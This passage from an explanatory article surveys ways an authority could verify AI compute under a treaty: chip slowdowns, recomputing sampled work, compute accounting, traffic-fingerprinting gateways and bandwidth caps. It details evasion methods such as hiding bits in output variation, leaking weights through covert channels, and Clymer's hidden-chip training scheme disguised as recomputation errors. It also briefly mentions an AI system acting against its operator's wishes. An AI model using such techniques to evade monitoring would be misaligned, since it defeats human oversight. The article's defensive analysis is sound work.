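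These slowdowns come from a simulation of Nvidia's A100, the generation before the H100, and cover models answering questions, not being trained. Ma and colleagues expect similar results on newer GPUs because those have the same kinds of memory. They argue that rewriting kernels would recover little of the lost speed, since the kernels they used already adapt to the hardware. That seems plausible, but a chip holder with months to experiment might do better.

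The circuits respond to the way language models use memory, so they don't need a list of models or a way to identify weights. However, they slow an approved model as much as a forbidden one. Ma and colleagues leave the decision about when to slow the chip to a trusted authority, which would send a signed command, or to a future detector on the chip that recognises dangerous behaviour.

An 80% loss makes a job take five times as long. A holder with enough chips could make up for this by using five times as many, unless the authority also limited how many chips it could have. The slowdown would be more useful in an emergency, such as an AI system acting against its operator's wishes, because it would give people more time to respond. The controls took at most 80,000 clock cycles to settle, or less than a tenth of a millisecond on an A100.

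### The cost of giving up general chips

GPUs are popular partly because they can run model designs that didn't exist when their owners bought them. A chip that ran only the leading language models of 2016, the year before transformers appeared, would have been nearly useless a few years later. Buyers of transformer-only chips take the same risk. These chips also couldn't run weather forecasts or most other scientific work, so countries would still need some general accelerators and some way to control them.

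Hardwired chips become outdated faster than GPUs. Llama 3.1 was about a year and a half old when Taalas introduced HC1, although the company says it can now turn a new model into a chip in two months. The Next Platform reports that the next generation should hold 20 billion weights per chip, so a model with a trillion weights would need about 50 chips. Changing the model would mean replacing all 50, whereas a GPU's owner only has to load a new file.

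An authority might welcome this, since nobody could upgrade the chips to run a more capable model. But it couldn't withdraw approval by updating a list. If someone discovered a dangerous ability in a hardwired model after a million chips had shipped, the authority would have to recall them unless they already had off-switches like Petrie's.

All of these designs apply only to new chips. Petrie cites an estimate that the total computing power of Nvidia's chips doubles every 10 months. If that continued, and every chip sold from today had the new restrictions, older chips would provide only about 8% of the total after three years. But the older chips that had not failed or been retired would be as powerful as before. A government that already had 10,000 unrestricted GPUs could keep running any model on them.

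## Checking declared computation from outside the chip

An authority could let chips run anything, require their operators to declare what they ran, and test the declarations afterwards. Operators could then write new kernels without waiting for approval, which would remove one of the main disadvantages of a sealed image. But the authority would discover a violation only after the chip had produced the result.

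According to Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a working paper from the research organisation RAND, a verification system has to show that the declared work happened and followed the rules, that the operator's known data centres did nothing else, and that the operator has no secret ones. A list of approved weights could be one of the rules, but it would be of little use unless the authority could confirm the declarations.

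### Recomputing a sample of the work

For each job, the operator would record the weights, code, input and output, and send the authority a hash of the record. The authority would learn nothing useful about the record from the hash, but could use it to detect later changes. The authority would then request the records for a random sample of hashes, run each declared program on its own machines, and compare the output with the declared one.

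Repeating a declared computation checks the result against the approved weights, whereas a hash checks only the weight file. Suppose the operator declares that it multiplied the approved matrix W, with rows (1, 2) and (3, 4), by x = (1, 1) and got (4, 6). The authority repeats the multiplication and gets (3, 7), so the declaration is false. The chip may have computed Wᵀx or used different weights.

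If a fraction f of the records is false, a randomly chosen record is true with probability 1 − f. The chance that n random records include at least one false one is therefore

1 − (1 − f)^n.

With f = 1% and n = 300, the chance is about 95%. The total number of records hardly matters, so 300 samples work as well for a billion records as for a million. To keep the chance at 95%, the authority needs about 3/f samples.

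Rare violations require many more samples. Suppose an operator hides 5,000 answers from a forbidden model among a billion ordinary ones, so that f is 0.0005%. A sample of 300 would have a 0.15% chance of including one. The authority would need about 600,000 samples, which is still 0.06% of the work. Recomputation therefore takes little work even when the violation is small, as long as the authority can reliably tell a false record from a true one. If one honest record in 10,000 failed the comparison, those 600,000 samples would produce about 60 false alarms and three real violations.

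### Why honest runs give different answers

Computers round the results of arithmetic, so the order of the steps can affect the answer. For example, a computer that keeps three digits adds 0.4 to 100 and rounds 100.4 to 100. Adding another 0.4 gives 100 again. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 0.8, and adding 100 gives 100.8, which it rounds to 101. A GPU adds thousands of numbers in parallel, and the order can vary from run to run.

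These differences are tiny, but if two possible next tokens have nearly equal scores, a rounding difference can change which one a language model produces. The rest of the answer depends on that token, so two runs of the same declared computation may produce quite different text.

Baker and colleagues list six obstacles to repeating a model's output exactly, and think operators could remove them all with fairly simple changes. For example, the operator can record the random seed, the number that determines the model's random choices. Some mixture-of-experts models send a token to a different expert when the best one is busy with other users' requests, so the authority has to rerun the whole batch of requests together. Whole-number arithmetic avoids most of the rounding problem. Google has trained models on fully repeatable systems, and its TPUs have long given repeatable results.

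More recent work suggests exact repetition is becoming practical. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) cites 2025 research by the AI company Thinking Machines Lab and others, which found that many fast systems already give bit-for-bit identical outputs if the hardware, kernels and batch size stay the same. In April 2026 the Chinese company DeepSeek released kernels whose results don't depend on the batch, reportedly with little loss of speed. An operator would still have to log details such as the kernel versions and how it divided the model between chips.

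Until the authority can repeat a computation exactly, it has to tolerate small differences, and an operator could hide messages in them. If the authority would accept either "big" or "large" as the next word, the operator can send one bit by choosing between them. Cankaya and colleagues estimate that an operator could hide about 0.1 bits in each token when the outputs are checked with the random seeds fixed, compared with about 17 bits if nobody checked. They base this on experiments by Rinberg and colleagues (2025), who checked the outputs of an Alibaba model with 30 billion weights.

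### Running the check without exposing the model

To recompute an answer, the authority needs the weights and the user's prompt, and few companies or governments would hand those to a rival. Baker and colleagues suggest recomputing answers in a small shared facility, which they call a trusted cluster. The authority would supply and guard the computers, so it could rely on their results. The operator would control the room around them and everything that left it, so the authority would learn little more than whether each record passed.

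If the authority also distrusts the only chips fast enough to repeat the work, it could connect those chips to a small, simple processor of its own. The processor would send them only the declared input and compare their output with the declared output itself, so a dishonest chip couldn't just copy the expected answer.

Cryptography might eventually replace the shared facility. A zero-knowledge proof shows that a calculation is correct without revealing the private data in it. zkLLM, a research system from 2024, took about 13 minutes on one GPU to prove a single run of a model with 13 billion weights. That is far too slow to cover every answer, but three GPUs could prove about 300 sampled answers a day. Larger models would take longer.

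The declared program may also be deceptive. Baker and colleagues describe code that answers safety questions with a different, safer model. If the authority ran this code, the outputs would still match. Somebody therefore still has to review the code, although the authority could do so after the work is done and only for the jobs it sampled.

Recomputation can also check training, which a list of finished weights can't cover. The operator saves copies of the model during the run, and the authority repeats the steps between two consecutive copies. In the earlier training example, W has rows (1, 2) and (3, 4), and one step on x = (1, 1) changes the first row to (0.9, 1.9). Given W, x and the correct output, the authority can repeat the step and check whether it gets the same matrix.

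An operator might try to fake this by writing code that ignores the example and replaces the weights with numbers hidden in the training data. To prevent this, the authority could require every new set of weights to equal the old set plus an adjustment, and calculate the adjustment with its own code. It could also require random starting weights and a random order of examples, which makes it harder to invent a training history afterwards. Baker and colleagues caution that researchers have tested these defences only in limited experiments, and that new attacks may get around them.

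The same approach works for many non-AI programs. A weather forecaster could save the state of a simulation every few minutes, and the authority could rerun a few of the intervals. The forecaster wouldn't need approval for its kernels, but it would have to keep the records.

### Work that nobody declares

Sampling tests only existing records. If an operator runs a forbidden model without recording it, the authority has no record of that run to sample, and every declared result can still be correct.

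The authority therefore also needs to compare the declared work with the amount the chips could have done, which Baker and colleagues call compute accounting. Suppose a data centre has 1,000 chips that each perform 10^15 operations a second, and its declarations leave 40% of their capacity unexplained. Over 30 days, or about 2.6 million seconds, the unexplained capacity comes to

1,000 × 10^15 × 0.4 × 2.6 million ≈ 10^24 operations,

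which would reach the 10^24 threshold in MIRI's draft treaty. If the authority could reduce the unexplained share to 5%, the same chips would need about 231 days to reach 10^24. Larger data centres need more precise accounting, as the earlier example of 10,000 GPUs with 1% unreported showed.

An honest operator can also have a large gap, because chips spend much of their time waiting for data. Baker and colleagues report that AI chips achieve from less than 1% to around 90% of their maximum speed, depending on the job and the software. Suppose the operator of the 1,000 chips declares work equal to 30% of the maximum for the month. If the authority thinks good software reaches 50%, it will conclude that the declared work took 60% of the month and that the other 40% is unexplained. But if the operator's software reached only 30%, the declared work took the whole month.

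Baker and colleagues suggest assuming that operators use their chips efficiently, and helping those who don't to improve their software. The authority could also measure the chips' power use and work out from it how many operations they performed, but this is difficult because the energy per operation depends on the type of calculation, the temperature and how often the chip fetches data from memory. Comparing readings with those from known workloads, as in the classifiers discussed earlier, could reduce the uncertainty.

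A dishonest operator would try to make its declared work look bigger, perhaps by declaring the same job twice or by adding calculations to the declared code that the chips never performed. The authority can search for duplicates, but Baker and colleagues expect the useless calculations to be harder to find. A clever reviewer might notice them in the code, but ordinary AI programs also contain some wasted work.

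None of this reveals a secret data centre. Baker and colleagues propose tracking chips from the factory until they are destroyed, and encouraging employees to report violations. They suggest that the operator regularly send relevant staff to an office the authority controls, so that a visit wouldn't identify anyone as an informer. Large AI projects usually involve hundreds of people, which makes a secret harder to keep, but a government could limit how many people know and choose loyal ones.

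### Fingerprinting everything that enters or leaves

Hidden computation is of little use if its results can't leave a data centre. Cankaya and colleagues propose recording all traffic between the centre and the outside world, so that the operator would later have to explain any part of it.

All the cables would pass through a gateway, which would work as follows:

1. The gateway removes hidden signals from the traffic.
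2. It hashes the contents of the messages and sends only the hashes to the authority.
3. The operator stores the messages.
4. The authority later picks some hashes, and the operator delivers the matching messages to a secure facility.
5. The facility repeats the declared work to see whether it produces the same messages.

The first step matters because the operator can freely choose some parts of messages. Each internet connection uses a port number, for instance, and choosing between 5000 and 5001 would send one bit. The gateway would replace such numbers with random ones. It would also hold messages briefly and release them on a fixed schedule, so the operator couldn't send signals by varying the gaps between them.

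Whoever chose the random numbers could use them to send signals too. To prevent this, the operator and the authority would each pick a number, exchange hashes that commit them to their choices, and then reveal the numbers and combine them. If the operator picked 0110 and the authority picked 1010, the result would be 1100, which has a 1 wherever the two differ. In practice the numbers would be much longer. Neither party can control the result, and it is random if either one picked its number at random.

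Treaty parties would also struggle to agree on a processor that both trusted. Cankaya and colleagues avoid this problem by using optical splitters, simple glass parts that copy the light in a fibre. The authority could supply the device that computes the hashes, and a splitter would give the operator a copy of everything that device sent. The operator could confirm that the authority received only correct hashes. The authority could check the operator's equipment in the same way. Both sides would have to inspect the splitters, but these contain no software.

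The hashes could still leak information if each covered too little text. A language model may have a vocabulary of about 200,000 tokens, so if every token had its own hash, the authority could hash all 200,000 and see which one matched. Cankaya and colleagues recommend putting at least 10 tokens in each message, or hashing many messages together.

The storage looks affordable. They estimate that a data centre with 100,000 GPUs might send out 200 million tokens a second, each in a message of about 200 bytes, which comes to 40 gigabytes a second, or about 1,260 petabytes a year. Hard drives to hold this would cost around €22.5 million, less than 1% of the cost of the data centre, and a sensible system would store much less. Recording the traffic between servers inside the data centre would be far harder. Baker and colleagues estimate that a single connection carries around 100 gigabytes a second,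 which would fill a one-terabyte drive in 10 seconds.

Cankaya and colleagues have designed the gateway but not built it. Their small software simulation handled about 39 megabits a second, while a typical link at the edge of a data centre carries 100 gigabits. Other researchers have built devices that clean traffic at that speed. Cankaya and colleagues expect a demonstration to take a small team of engineers a few months. Nobody has tested the complete design against attackers.

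### What could still get out

The largest remaining leak is the 0.1 bits per token that an operator can hide in a model's answers. For 200,000 GPUs that each produce 2,000 tokens a second, Cankaya and colleagues calculate a leak of about 40 megabits a second. At that rate, an operator could send out a one-terabyte model in less than three days. The calculation assumes that every GPU is fully busy and that the operator controls all the outputs, so a real leak would probably be smaller.

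An unapproved model's answers are much smaller than its weights. An answer of 1,000 tokens takes at most 17,000 bits, so a leak of 40 megabits per second could carry more than 2,000 such answers a second. To prevent people from using an unapproved model, an authority would need to close this leak almost completely, which would require nearly exact recomputation.

Faked hardware failures would leak much less. If the operator chose when to cut off an answer of up to 8,000 tokens, each cut-off could carry about 13 bits. At normal failure rates, a data centre with 200,000 GPUs would have about 96 failures a day, enough to leak around 1,200 bits. At that rate, leaking one 1,000-token answer could take two weeks. But a single failure would be enough to leak a yes or no, and Cankaya and colleagues accept that they can't block every bit.

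The gateway also has to be the only way for data to get out. The operator owns the building and might send signals by radio, through the power lines or through changes in temperature, and these channels would need separate safeguards. The design doesn't limit hidden messages in users' prompts, so an operator could use prompts to tell a secret program what to do.

### Limiting the traffic between groups of chips

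The authority could also make the connections between chips too slow for training. This relies on training needing far more bandwidth than answering users' questions. For Meta's largest Llama 3.1 model, Scher and Thiergart found that each group of 128 H100s needs about 131 gigabytes a second for training but only 85 kilobytes a second for users' questions. The training figure is so high because each group sends 810 gigabytes of weight adjustments every 6.2 seconds.

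They suggest capping each group's traffic at 1 megabit a second (125 kilobytes) in each direction. That is enough for text, but a single exchange of adjustments would take about 75 days. Even the low-bandwidth training methods mentioned earlier, which need about 13 megabytes a second, would run about 100 times too slowly. An operator could send less data by splitting a model's layers between groups, but Scher and Thiergart estimate that this would still be about 2,000 times slower than Meta's training run.

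Loading the finished model would also take 75 days, so the operator would need a faster connection for short periods, perhaps once every 48 hours. This schedule could make a hash of the weights more useful, because if a large model can enter only while the fast connection is open, the authority can check every file that enters then. But smaller models could still arrive through the slow connection. A model with 7 billion weights, compressed to 4 bits each, takes up 3.5 gigabytes and would arrive in about eight hours.

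Scher and Thiergart think engineers could develop such limits in less than two years, mostly from existing equipment. But their figures come from a model that Meta released in 2024, and they call the 1-megabit cap an illustration. They extrapolated their estimate of text traffic from a test with 16 GPUs. Images and video need much more data than text, so models that produce them might need separate machines with closer supervision.

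### Would the limits slow training?

Clymer (2026), in *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?*, argues that bandwidth limits might not slow training much, even when combined with recomputation. The main reason is reinforcement learning, now a large part of how companies train models. The model attempts many tasks, a program scores the attempts, and training adjusts the weights to make successful attempts more likely. Producing the attempts is much like answering users' questions, so it needs little bandwidth.

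Clymer imagines an operator that has declared 95% of its chips and hidden the other 5%. The declared chips produce attempts to train on, and the hidden chips use them to adjust the weights. The hidden chips can't process every attempt, but several studies suggest that training on only the most informative 5% works about as well as training on all of them. Current recomputation methods tolerate errors in about 1% of the output, so the operator could disguise the best 1% of the attempts as errors. New weights would go back to the declared chips in pieces of about 3 gigabytes, each taking around eight hours at 100 kilobytes a second.

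Several steps in this plan are uncertain. Clymer spent about a week on the question, and nobody appears to have trained a leading model this way. The studies that support each step used smaller models or tested one technique at a time, and the losses might add up if the techniques are combined. Even so, the argument gives reason to doubt that training always needs far more communication than answering questions.

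Clymer proposes three stricter measures and thinks that any one of them would probably make training impractical with current methods:

- **Accounting:** The authority confirms that approved work used more than 95% of the declared chips' computing power or memory. The operator would then gain little from the remainder, because it may already have about that much hidden elsewhere.
- **Recomputation:** Less than 0.01% of the output can carry hidden data. The operator would have to discard nearly all of its attempts, far more than any published method can tolerate.
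- **Memory wipes:** The authority has the chips erase their memory every few minutes, so a 3-gigabyte piece never finishes arriving.

To confirm a wipe, the authority would tell the chips to fill their memory with random data and would then ask for samples at short notice. The data must be slow to generate, or the chips could leave the memory free and produce each sample on request. The check has to be extremely thorough, because a one-gigabyte model could hide in 0.005% of the 19,200 gigabytes of memory in a rack of 100 GPUs with 192 gigabytes each. Clymer thinks this may be impractical.

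The original analysis found no working system that met any of these thresholds. In a later note, Clymer was more hopeful about recomputation and the memory accounting, and expected prototypes of some measures within a few months. Clymer also estimated that developers would need at least a year to find training methods that avoided the stricter measures, unless AI systems sped up the research. That delay might give governments time to install something more permanent.

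Like the classifiers, these traffic limits can't distinguish an approved model from an unapproved one of the same size, so an authority would still need recomputation or a check on the weights.

### What the draft treaty would allow

MIRI's draft treaty relies on this kind of outside checking. Under *Article VII*, inspectors would continuously verify how declared data centres used their chips. The article lists cameras, measurements of power and network traffic, mechanisms on the chips, declarations of the work, and reruns of that work at the inspection agency's own facility.

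The agency could also restrict the chips. The article lists limits on the bandwidth and delay between chips, their arithmetic rate and memory bandwidth, and the numerical precision of their calculations. Limiting precision can help separate AI from other work because AI models usually use numbers of 16 bits or fewer, while many scientific simulations need 64. A data-centre GPU limited to 64-bit arithmetic could still run those simulations but would run AI models more than ten times slower.

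The article doesn't mention a list of approved weights, but it allows restrictions beyond the ones it names, so the agency could add such a list later. If the agency decided that, even with the checks, it couldn't rule out prohibited work on some chips, the operator would have to switch them off, and inspectors or another approved method would continually confirm that they stayed off.
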